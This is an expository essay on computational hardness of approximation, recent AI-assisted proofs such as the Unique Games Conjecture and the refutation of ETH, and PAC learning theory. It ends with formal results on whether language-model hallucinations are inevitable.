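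In the knapsack problem, we have n items with weights and values and want the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. Finding it is NP-hard, but for any ε > 0 we can efficiently find a selection worth at least 1 − ε times as much. Let V be the highest value among the items light enough to fit. We round every value down to a multiple of εV/n, which lowers the value of any selection by at most εV. The best selection is worth at least V, so the selection that is best under the rounded values is worth at least 1 − ε times the optimum. Measured in units of εV/n, the rounded values are whole numbers that add up to at most n²/ε. A program can go through the items one at a time and record the lightest selection for each possible total value, which takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million steps, and halving ε only doubles the number.

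### Where guessing is hard to beat

*3SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three different variables or their negations, as in "x or y or not z". In *MAX-3SAT*, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

A clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can guarantee this fraction without randomness by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher average when the remaining variables are set at random. Johan Håstad proved that, for every ε > 0, achieving a ratio of 7/8 + ε is NP-hard. According to *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this is true even of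 formulas that some assignment satisfies completely. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying even 87.6% of the clauses in every such formula, although the simple method above achieves 87.5%.

An ordinary NP-hardness proof is too weak to show that a problem is hard to approximate. It translates one problem into another so that "yes" instances stay "yes" and "no" instances stay "no". But a "no" instance of 3SAT might have an assignment that satisfies all but one of a million clauses. To rule out good approximations, the translation has to produce formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable.

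### The PCP theorem

The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, provides such a translation. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs", and the theorem's original form concerns how much of a proof a verifier has to read. Every "yes" instance of a problem in NP has a short proof, but a false proof may contain a single error that a spot check would probably miss. The theorem states that we can rewrite these proofs so that, for an input of size n, a verifier needs only about log n coin tosses and a fixed number of bits from the proof, regardless of its length. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true statement and rejects any supposed proof of a false one with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to less than one in a million.

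The other form of the theorem concerns formulas. For some constant γ > 0, a polynomial-time program can convert any 3SAT formula into another one such that:

- if some assignment satisfies the original, some assignment satisfies every clause of the new formula;
- otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fraction γ of the new clauses.

An algorithm for MAX-3SAT with a ratio above 1 − γ could tell these cases apart by counting the clauses its solution satisfies. It would therefore solve 3SAT, so achieving such a ratio is NP-hard.

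We can derive each form from the other. Given the conversion, the proof is an assignment to the new formula, and the verifier checks one random clause by reading three bits. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, each check fails with probability at least γ. If γ = 0.01, then 69 checks catch a false proof at least half the time and read 207 bits.

For the converse, suppose the verifier reads ten bits. About log n coin tosses have only polynomially many possible outcomes, so we can write down the verifier's check for each one. The ten bits have 1,024 possible values. We can exclude each value that leads to rejection with a ten-literal clause, then use extra variables to split that clause into eight clauses of three literals. Each outcome therefore needs at most 8,192 clauses. If the statement is false, at least half the outcomes lead to rejection, and each of those has at least one violated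 clause, so γ is at least 1/16,384.

### Dinur's amplification

Irit Dinur published a simpler proof in 2007, which starts with a tiny gap and enlarges it. Suppose we want to colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that the endpoints of every edge differ. If the graph has m edges and this is impossible, every colouring fails on at least one edge, which is a fraction 1/m of the total. This fraction is the gap, and Dinur's method doubles it each round until it reaches a fixed constant.

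Dinur's construction catches more failures by checking many edges at once, and it keeps each check to two labels by making the labels longer. Each vertex's label lists proposed colours for all the vertices within t steps. Each new constraint follows a random walk of about t steps and compares the lists at the walk's two ends. The walk covers about t edges, so it is more likely than a single edge to include a failure. Lists at different vertices might contradict each other. To make the constraints catch most of these contradictions, Dinur first modifies the graph so that random walks spread quickly over all of it.

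The labels are now far too long. To shorten them, Dinur replaces each constraint with a fixed number of smaller ones, which together check an encoded version of the two lists. One way to do this uses the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. Shortening the labels undoes part of the increase in the gap, but if t is large enough, the gap still doubles. A graph with a million edges needs at most about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If each round multiplies the size by at most C, the final size is at most m·C^(log₂ m), or m^(1+log₂ C), which is polynomial in m.

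### From a small gap to seven eighths

The basic theorem gives only some constant γ, which may be tiny. Håstad proved a stronger result about systems of linear equations on bits, each of the form x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 0 or x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 1. A random assignment satisfies half of the equations on average. Håstad showed that, for any small constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than 1/2 + ε (described in Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*).

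Each equation is equivalent to four clauses that exclude its four wrong settings. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and one that violates it satisfies exactly three. So if no assignment satisfies more than 1/2 + ε of the equations, none satisfies more than

$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)+\tfrac34\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)=\tfrac78+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

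of the clauses. This proves the bound for formulas that are nearly satisfiable. Håstad needed a different argument for fully satisfiable ones.

Linear equations also show that relaxing a promise can make a problem much harder. If all the equations can hold at once, Gaussian elimination (solving for one variable and substituting it into the others) finds a solution quickly. If only 99% of them can hold, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 51%.

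### The best cut

In *MAX-CUT*, we divide the vertices of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible cross between them. A random division cuts half the edges on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation ratio of about 0.878.

Their algorithm first replaces the two sides with directions in space. It assigns a vector vᵢ of length 1 to each vertex so as to maximise the sum over all edges of

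$$\frac{1-v_i\cdot v_j}{2}.$$

If the vectors could only point in two opposite directions, this sum would be the number of edges cut. Allowing all directions can only raise the maximum. *Semidefinite programming*, a generalisation of linear programming, finds this new maximum to any desired accuracy. The algorithm then cuts space in half with a random plane through the origin.

The plane separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, while their edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the sum. The ratio of the probability to the contribution is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845 ≈ 0.878. For a cycle of five vertices, the best vectors put neighbours 144° apart, and the sum is about 4.52. The plane then cuts each edge with probability 0.8, so it cuts four edges on average, which is the most any division can cut.

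Until 2026, the best NP-hardness result for MAX-CUT ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, so an algorithm with a ratio of 0.9 seemed possible.

### Unique games

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap and many others. In a *unique game*, every variable takes one of k labels, and every constraint links two variables so that each label of one allows exactly one label of the other. An example is a list of equations such as x − y = 3, with arithmetic modulo 10.

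If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. In each connected group of variables, we try up to k labels for one variable, and the constraints determine the rest. This method fails if even 1% of the constraints are wrong, because one wrong constraint can make all the later labels wrong. The *Unique Games Conjecture* states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε.

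The link to MAX-CUT uses the theorem behind majority rule's advantage in avoiding cycles. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell replace each variable of a unique game with 2ᵏ vertices, one for each string of k bits. Dividing these vertices into two sides defines a function from strings to ±1, and the dictator function that copies bit i is meant to encode label i. The edges join strings that differ in each bit with probability 0.845, so a dictator function cuts 84.5% of the edges. A function in which no bit has much influence cuts at most about 74.2%, which is what majority rule cuts when there are many voters.

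A cut containing noticeably more than 74.2% of the edges must therefore use functions with influential bits, and these bits can be used to choose labels that satisfy a substantial share of the unique game's constraints. If the Unique Games Conjecture holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cut of about 84.5% of the edges from graphs in which no cut exceeds about 74.2%. The ratio of these figures is the same 0.878.

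### The proof of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an unreleased internal model, along with a version verified by the proof-checking program Lean. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, describes the proof as a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, says the main new device is an encoding of labels with carefully chosen random noise. The noise rarely changes what an honest encoding decodes to, but it lets the tests catch dishonest encodings that could otherwise pass. A day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human seemed to have understood the proof yet.

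The release also contains direct proofs for several individual problems. One proves that beating Goemans and Williamson's ratio for MAX-CUT is NP-hard. Another concerns *vertex cover*, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both its endpoints gives a cover at most twice the minimum size, and achieving any fixed ratio below 2 is now known to be NP-hard.

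The conjecture also has a consequence for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a given type as possible. In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra proved that, if the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, a basic semidefinite program gives the best ratio achievable in polynomial time for each of these problems. That ratio is the lowest value, over all instances, of the true optimum divided by the program's optimum.

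Brakensiek and colleagues used this result to study *MAX SAT*, in which clauses can have any length. Short clauses make the problem harder, because a random assignment satisfies a one-literal clause only half the time. The team started from an example by Halperin and Zwick that has two large families of variables, X and Y, and three types of clause.

| Clause | Total weight |
|---|---|
| not x | 17 |
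| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or not y | 30 |
| y₁ or y₂ or y₃ or y₄ | 12 |

Making all the x variables false satisfies the first type, but then the second type requires every y to be false, which violates the third. If a fraction p of the x variables and a fraction q of the y variables are true, the satisfied weight is about

$$17(1-p)+30\bigl(1-(1-p)^3q\bigr)+12\bigl(1-(1-q)^4\bigr).$$

This is at most 48.25, at p ≈ 0.344 and q ≈ 0.439. The semidefinite program has a value of at least 55.10, so the ratio is at most 0.8756, just above 7/8. Brakensiek and colleagues lowered this bound by adding more types of clause, to 0.8742 with clauses of up to five literals and to 0.8734 with up to nine. So no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 7/8 for MAX SAT unless P = NP.

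| Problem | Ratio of the best algorithm | NP-hard ratios before October 2026 | NP-hard ratios now |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-CUT | 0.878 | Above 0.941 | Above 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Below 1.414 | Below 2 |
| MAX SAT | 0.797 | Above 0.875 | 0.8734 and above |

The exact limit is now known for MAX-CUT and vertex cover, but not for MAX SAT. Raghavendra's theorem provides a generic algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best ratio for MAX SAT, but the theorem does not give that ratio's value, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

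### Colouring a three-colourable graph

The Unique Games Conjecture cannot hold for fully satisfiable games, because those are easy to solve. But in graph colouring, we are usually guaranteed that an exact solution exists. For example, we know that a graph can be coloured with three colours, and we want to find a colouring that uses only a few more. Khot therefore proposed a second conjecture, about *d-to-1 games*, in which each label of one variable allows d labels of the other. When d is at least 2, choosing one label no longer determines all the rest.

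Fei and colleagues proved the case d = 4. For every ε > 0 and a large enough number of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games that some labelling satisfies completely from those in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε of the constraints. They posted the proof on 14 September 2026, three days after co-author Dor Minzer first heard rumours of OpenAI's result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI's October release includes a result on fully satisfiable 2-to-1 games.

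It follows that colouring a three-colourable graph with k colours is NP-hard for any fixed k of at least 3. Previously, this had been proved only for k up to five. The best known polynomial-time algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours for n vertices, ignoring constant factors, or about 16 for a million vertices. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose number of colours grows extremely slowly with n. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Fei and colleagues prove hardness even when the number of colours grows with n, but only as fast as a logarithm applied up to about ten times in succession.

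### The closest lattice point

The *closest vector problem* is to find the point of an n-dimensional lattice nearest to a given target point. Solving it exactly has been known to be NP-hard since 1981. By 2003, researchers had extended this result to approximation factors that grow almost as fast as a power of n. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced NP-hardness for a factor that is an actual power of n. Weisstein's *Closest Vector Problem* gives this factor as n^(1/400). The proof does not use the PCP theorem.

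The exponent 1/400 makes a difference only for lattices of enormous dimension. With a million dimensions, n^(1/400) is 1.035. The cryptographer Chris Peikert, interviewed in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), gives the older factor as n^(1/log log n). With logarithms to base 2, the new factor is larger only when n exceeds 2^(2^400). But within days people had used AI models to raise the exponent, and *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε} and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) proves NP-hardness for n^(1/2−ε) for every small ε > 0.

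Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains that the proof first turns a formula into quadratic equations. For instance, "a or b or c" becomes u = (1 − a)(1 − b) and u(1 − c) = 0, where u is an extra variable and each variable is 0 or 1. Replacing each product of two variables with a new unknown makes the equations linear, but most solutions of the linear equations don't come from actual products. Song's construction encodes the equations so that any solution with few nonzero entries gives a satisfying assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, the target differs from some codeword in few bits; otherwise it is far from every codeword. A standard step then converts codewords into lattice points and a difference of d bits into a distance of √d, so an approximation factor of nearly n for codes becomes nearly √n for lattices.

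The exponent probably cannot reach 1/2. Aharonov and Regev showed that at a factor of C√n, for some constant C, there is a short proof that a target is close to the lattice when it is close, and a short proof that it is far away when it is far. If the problem were NP-hard at that factor, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most researchers doubt. Still, the best polynomial-time algorithms achieve only nearly exponential factors. Lattice cryptography uses related problems with factors such as n or n^1.5, which are above √n, so Song's theorem does not show that breaking it is NP-hard.

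The reduction also produces very large lattices. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, Gao's formulas give a lattice with about n³² dimensions for a 3SAT instance with n variables and clauses in total, if the hardness factor is the dimension raised to the power 0.25. If the exponent is 0.45, the lattice has about n⁴⁸⁵ dimensions. Both are polynomial, but n = 100 gives about 10⁶⁴ dimensions even in the first case. The theorem therefore gives little information about lattices with 1,000 dimensions.

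### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

All the results so far assume only that P ≠ NP, which leaves open how much time hard problems need. An algorithm for 3SAT that took n^(log n) steps would be compatible with P ≠ NP but far faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Many researchers therefore assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

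In October 2026, AI models refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal model found on 16 October without human input, and which the company has formalised in Lean. The running time is 2^(o(n)), meaning that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. OpenAI announced a similar result on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as

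$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

This is still far more than any polynomial, so it doesn't affect P ≠ NP. The reduction in the exponent also grows very slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be n for a formula with 65,536 variables, and about 0.66n for one with 2¹⁰⁰.

Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated bound searches exhaustively on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the version in the main text does so whenever there are fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is therefore false as a statement about all n, but OpenAI's algorithm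 saves nothing on any formula that anyone could write down. Szeider's figures apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, and other versions may have smaller thresholds.

In the same month, Anthropic disproved another conjecture by a similarly small margin. The conjecture was that no algorithm for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers can improve on the obvious running-time exponent of 2. Anthropic's algorithm has an exponent of 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the running time even if the constant factors were equal.

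### Results that lose their premise

An NP-hardness proof translates one problem into another, so it remains valid however hard 3SAT turns out to be. The theorems on MAX-3SAT, MAX-CUT, colouring and closest vectors are unaffected. Theorems that assume ETH also remain correct, but their assumption is false, so they no longer give lower bounds. For example, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues used ETH in *Mind the Gap?* to show that approximating the closest vector to within some constant factor takes exponential time. The problem may still take that long, since a faster algorithm for 3SAT does not by itself give a faster one for lattice problems, but the theorem is no longer evidence that it does.

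The loss matters most for problems that are probably not NP-hard, such as finding approximate equilibria. Suppose two players each have N strategies and their payoffs are between 0 and 1. In an *ε-approximate Nash equilibrium*, neither player can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by changing strategy. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that in some such equilibrium, each player simply picks at random from a list of about 12 ln N/ε² strategies, possibly with repeats. Trying every pair of lists takes N^(O(log N)) steps for fixed ε. If the problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have an algorithm about this fast, which most researchers also doubt. (For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the lists have about 8,300 entries, so this algorithm is hopeless in practice.)

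Braverman, Kun Ko and Weinstein showed that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can be much faster than N^(log N) at finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They turned a 3SAT formula with n variables into a game with N = 2^(√n) strategies, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since log₂ N is then √n, N^(log₂ N) equals 2ⁿ, so a much faster algorithm for the game would solve 3SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, which ETH rules out.

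A weaker hypothesis would restore part of the bound. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggests in the same Computational Complexity post that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, the reduction would then imply that these equilibria take about

$$N^{(\log N)^{2c-1}}$$

steps to find. With c = 0.9, the exponent is (log N)^0.8, close to the old bound. With c at or below 1/2, the reduction no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

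Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some constant ε, finding an approximate equilibrium with any total payoff takes nearly N^(log N) steps. His proof assumes a separate hypothesis about PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. This hypothesis allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a fixed power of log n. OpenAI's algorithm for 3SAT saves less than a factor of log n, so it does not refute the hypothesis, and Rubinstein's lower bound can still rely on it for now.

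## Learning that is probably approximately correct

A program that looks for the best cut of a graph is given the whole graph and is limited only by time. Someone who predicts new cases from old ones also lacks information. If all the bread we have eaten was nourishing, we expect the next loaf to be nourishing, and in 1739 David Hume asked what reasoning could support this expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot support the expectation, because it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot support it either, because inferring that the future will resemble the past from the fact that it has done so before assumes the point at issue. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

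The formal counterpart of the dilemma's logical half is that a finite sample does not determine the rule that produced it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds are tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, four rules still fit the results. For each untried kind, two of the four predict that it is tasty and two that it is not.

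### Valiant's definition

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, required learners only to be approximately correct with high probability. Suppose we want to know what kinds of marble a very large urn contains. If every marble is different, a small sample reveals little about the rest. But if we know that there are only ten kinds, then by Valiant's bound, 2,921 random draws give us a better than 99% chance of seeing kinds that together make up at least 99% of the urn. This holds whatever the proportions are, because we are likely to miss a kind only if it is rare.

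The same idea works for rules. Let H be a class of yes-or-no rules that contains the true rule f. The learner receives m inputs, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, together with f's answers. It then outputs a rule h, whose error is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input from D. The class H is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some learner can achieve

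$$P\bigl(\text{error}(h)\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

for every positive ε and δ, with a number of examples that depends on ε and δ but not on D or f.

The tolerance ε means that the learner's rule doesn't have to be exactly right. If an input comes up once in 1,000 draws on average, a sample of 370 misses it 69% of the time, and the learner may have no other way to find out its label. Getting this input wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error.

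The failure probability δ allows for unrepresentative samples. All 370 draws might happen to be the same input, and the learner's rule could then be wrong about nearly every other input. The definition sets no limit on the error in such cases, but it requires that they occur with probability at most δ.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose H is finite and the learner outputs any rule in H that agrees with all m examples. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A given bad rule agrees with all the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

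$$m\ge\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 2²⁰ rules (for example, all those we can describe in 20 bits), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives 370 examples. Each bad rule then has less than six chances in a billion of fitting the sample, and there are only about a million rules, so the chance that any bad rule fits is below 1%.

Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million takes only 184 more examples, but reducing ε from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the total number needed by ten. Doubling the number of rules in the class adds just 14 examples, so the class can be very large.

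If no rule in H is perfect, the learner can choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample of m examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most √(ln|H|/(2m)). With 2²⁰ rules, about 2,800 examples are enough to bring this excess down to 0.05.

### VC dimension

The counting argument fails for infinite classes, but some of these are easy to learn. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) considers rules that label every number below some threshold "yes" and all others "no". The learner picks any threshold between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no" in the sample. Its error can exceed ε only if the sample missed an interval of probability ε just below the true threshold, or another just above it. With m examples, each of these happens with probability at most e^(−εm), so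 ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 106 examples.

A class *shatters* a set of points if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them yes or no. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

| Rules that say yes to | VC dimension | A labelling they cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
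| Numbers below a threshold | 1 | No, yes (in increasing order) |
| Numbers in an interval | 2 | Yes, no, yes |
| Points in an upright rectangle | 4 | No to a point that lies between four others, yes to the others |
| Numbers x for which sin(θx) > 0 | Infinite | None, for suitably chosen points |

In the third row, the four other points are the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest. The last class has only one parameter, θ, so counting parameters can be misleading.

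If we ignore computing time, a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For dimension d, the number of examples needed lies between constant multiples of

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A finite dimension is enough because it limits how many labellings a class can produce. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 points, but upright rectangles can produce at most 4.1 million of them. For a class of dimension d, the number of labellings of m points grows no faster than mᵈ. The proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labels of these 2m points matter, so a counting argument like the one for finite classes applies.

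### No free lunch

Suppose that H shatters a set of 2m points and the learner gets only m examples. Let all 2m points be equally likely, and choose their true labels by tossing a fair coin for each. Whatever the coins show, some rule in H gives those labels. The learner sees at most half the points and gets each of the others wrong with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give it an expected error of at least 1/4.

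The UBC lecture notes on this theorem convert the lower bound on the average error into a lower bound on the probability of a large error. If the error is above 1/8 with probability p, its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7.

This is the *no-free-lunch theorem*. For every learner, some distribution and some rule in H produce an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalised the textbook version for computer checking. If the VC dimension is infinite, the theorem applies for every m, so the limit holds under both relaxations. Large finite classes have the same problem in practice. The class of all yes-or-no rules on 100-bit strings shatters the set of all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so even 2⁹⁹ examples are too few.

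The learner fails in a case that another learner, whose class contains only the true rule, would handle perfectly. An older version of the theorem, by David Wolpert, supports the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good on average. For example, any method of predicting three yes-or-no outcomes in turn is always right in one of the eight possible histories, makes one mistake in three of them, makes two mistakes in another three, and is always wrong in the last. A brief from the Santa Fe Institute credits Wolpert and Bill Macready with making Hume's observation mathematically precise.

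Wolpert's averages give every history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past outcomes carry no information about later ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that this assumption rules out the structure that learning relies on, and argues that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if we don't know what kind, and the learner prefers simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that nobody has justified the equal weights. The version with the constants 1/8 and 1/7 avoids this dispute because it states only that every learner does badly in some case.

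### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

The learner must choose H before seeing the data. Suppose someone looks at 370 examples and then picks a class with a single rule, which outputs yes only for the inputs labelled yes in the sample. The rule fits the sample perfectly, and with |H| = 1 the formula seems to guarantee an error of at most 1.3% with 99% confidence. But the rule outputs no for every new input, even if half of the correct answers are yes. The proof doesn't apply because (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that a rule chosen in advance, with error ε, fits the sample, and this rule was certain to fit.

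Future inputs must also come from the same distribution as the examples, though this requirement can be loosened a little. If a rule has an error of 5% and the distribution changes so that no input becomes more than three times as likely, the error is at most 15%. But if new kinds of input appear, there may be no such limit. Suppose the examples are all numbers below 10 with the label yes. Thresholds of 10 and 1,000 both fit them perfectly but give different labels to every number in between.

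### Does this answer Hume?

Valiant contrasted this approach with the traditional view of learning as "inducing" a general rule from information that is insufficient for a reliable deduction. A PAC guarantee is itself a deduction, because it is a proven theorem that most samples lead to a good rule. The theorem still needs premises about the world, and Valiant names two in the 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*. Future cases must resemble the ones the learner has seen, and they must contain a regularity that a feasible learner can detect.

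In their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*, Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni treat the problem of induction as a question about which methods are reliable. On that reading, learning theory provides much of an answer. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution, as long as there is one and it stays the same, but Hume was asking why we should believe that it will stay the same.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a more limited claim. Many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of rules, and we can judge the algorithm separately from the class. With enough data, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data is nearly the best in the class, and the rule that makes the most is nearly the worst. So choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes is better justified than choosing the one with the most, whatever the class. This is compatible with Wolpert's averages.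 If we label a million equally likely inputs by tossing coins, all the rules in a class of 2²⁰ will typically have error rates within about 0.3 percentage points of 50%, so the best rule is hardly better than the worst.

Their argument does not justify the class itself. The reasons for choosing it may come from earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that fully justifying a learning algorithm's predictions leads back to the original problem of induction.

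Of the two assumptions, it is easier to check that the class contained a good rule, because we can try the learner's choice on fresh examples. But by the time we have their labels, these examples are also in the past, so they cannot show that the next case will come from the same distribution. PAC learning therefore answers the formal problem about finite samples, and reduces Hume's problem to that assumption, which no sample can establish. In *A Statistical Learning Approach to a Problem of Induction*, Zhao doubts that the theory helps even with the less ambitious task of stating good rules of inference. Zhao argues that no general computation can determine whether the VC theorem applies to our situation as we want it to.

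### Few examples but too much computation

Valiant's own definition also requires the learner to run in polynomial time. Some enormous classes meet this requirement, such as 3SAT formulas with 100 variables, where the learner sees random assignments labelled by whether they satisfy an unknown formula. There are 1,293,600 possible clauses, and therefore 2¹²⁹³⁶⁰⁰ possible formulas. The learner starts with all the clauses and deletes every clause that a satisfying assignment violates. It never deletes a clause of the true formula, so it never accepts an assignment that it should reject. By the bound for finite classes, about 18 million examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The learner runs in polynomial time even though finding an assignment that satisfies a given 3SAT formula is NP-hard.

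Some much smaller classes probably cannot be learned by a fast program. Suppose each 128-bit key of a cipher defines a rule that maps a message to the first bit of its ciphertext. There are at most 2¹²⁸ such rules, so 1,867 examples are enough for the same ε and δ. But the learner still has to find a key that fits them. If a fast program could predict this bit for 95% of new messages, it could also distinguish the cipher from a random function, whose first output bit nobody can predict more than half the time.

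Valiant inferred that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable in polynomial time. Cryptographers have since shown how to build classes of such functions from any one-way function, and these classes remain unlearnable even if the learner can choose the inputs. This limit is conditional, because a fast program could find a suitable key if P equalled NP. The no-free-lunch theorem does not depend on any such assumption. Valiant also suggested that if only simple classes are learnable, a teacher would have to break complicated concepts into simple ones and teach them in order.

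### Language models that err infinitely often

PAC learners may make mistakes on rare inputs. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask whether unlimited training could eliminate mistakes. They treat a language model as a computable function from prompts to answers, which changes as the model receives training examples. The truth is a function f that gives the one correct answer to each prompt. A model *hallucinates* if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong answer to at least one prompt.

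Their proof constructs an f that contradicts the model. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the prompts, and let hᵢ be the model after training on the correct answers to the first i prompts. Define f(sᵢ) as an answer that differs from all those that h₀, h₁, …, hᵢ give to sᵢ. Then hₖ is wrong about every prompt from sₖ on, and in particular h₀ is wrong about every prompt. The function f is computable because we can find its values by running the model. The same construction works against a whole list of models, such as all those that run in polynomial time.

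However, the proof defines the correct answers, f, after fixing the model. A different program, one that computes f, answers every prompt correctly. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular model must make mistakes about arithmetic or geography, because the facts of those subjects were not chosen to contradict the model. Xu and colleagues infer that hallucination is inevitable for real models because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one. This follows only if we expect one model, trained only on questions and answers, to learn every computable task. They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to models that get information from external knowledge sources, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

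Choosing a class beforehand helps here too. Suppose we can list programs that always give an answer, and one of them computes f. The learner uses the first program on the list that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many programs come before the first correct one, so once the examples have ruled those out, the learner makes no further mistakes.

### How often they err

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model may be wrong about infinitely many prompts. They even strengthen the theorem by constructing a single truth function for which every computable model gives wrong answers. (This function cannot be computable, or a program that computes it would always be right.) They then prove that training can make the *probability* of a wrong answer as small as we like.

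The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. If a prompt appeared in training, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. For any distribution over prompts, some finite set of prompts accounts for, say, 99.9% of the probability. With enough training data, the program will almost certainly have stored answers to all of them.

| | Xu and colleagues | Suzuki and colleagues |
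|---|---|---|
| Truth | A computable function that contradicts the model | Any function, computable or not |
| Training data | Any number of correct examples | Enough correct examples, drawn independently from the distribution of future prompts |
| Measure of error | Number of prompts | Probability of a wrong answer |
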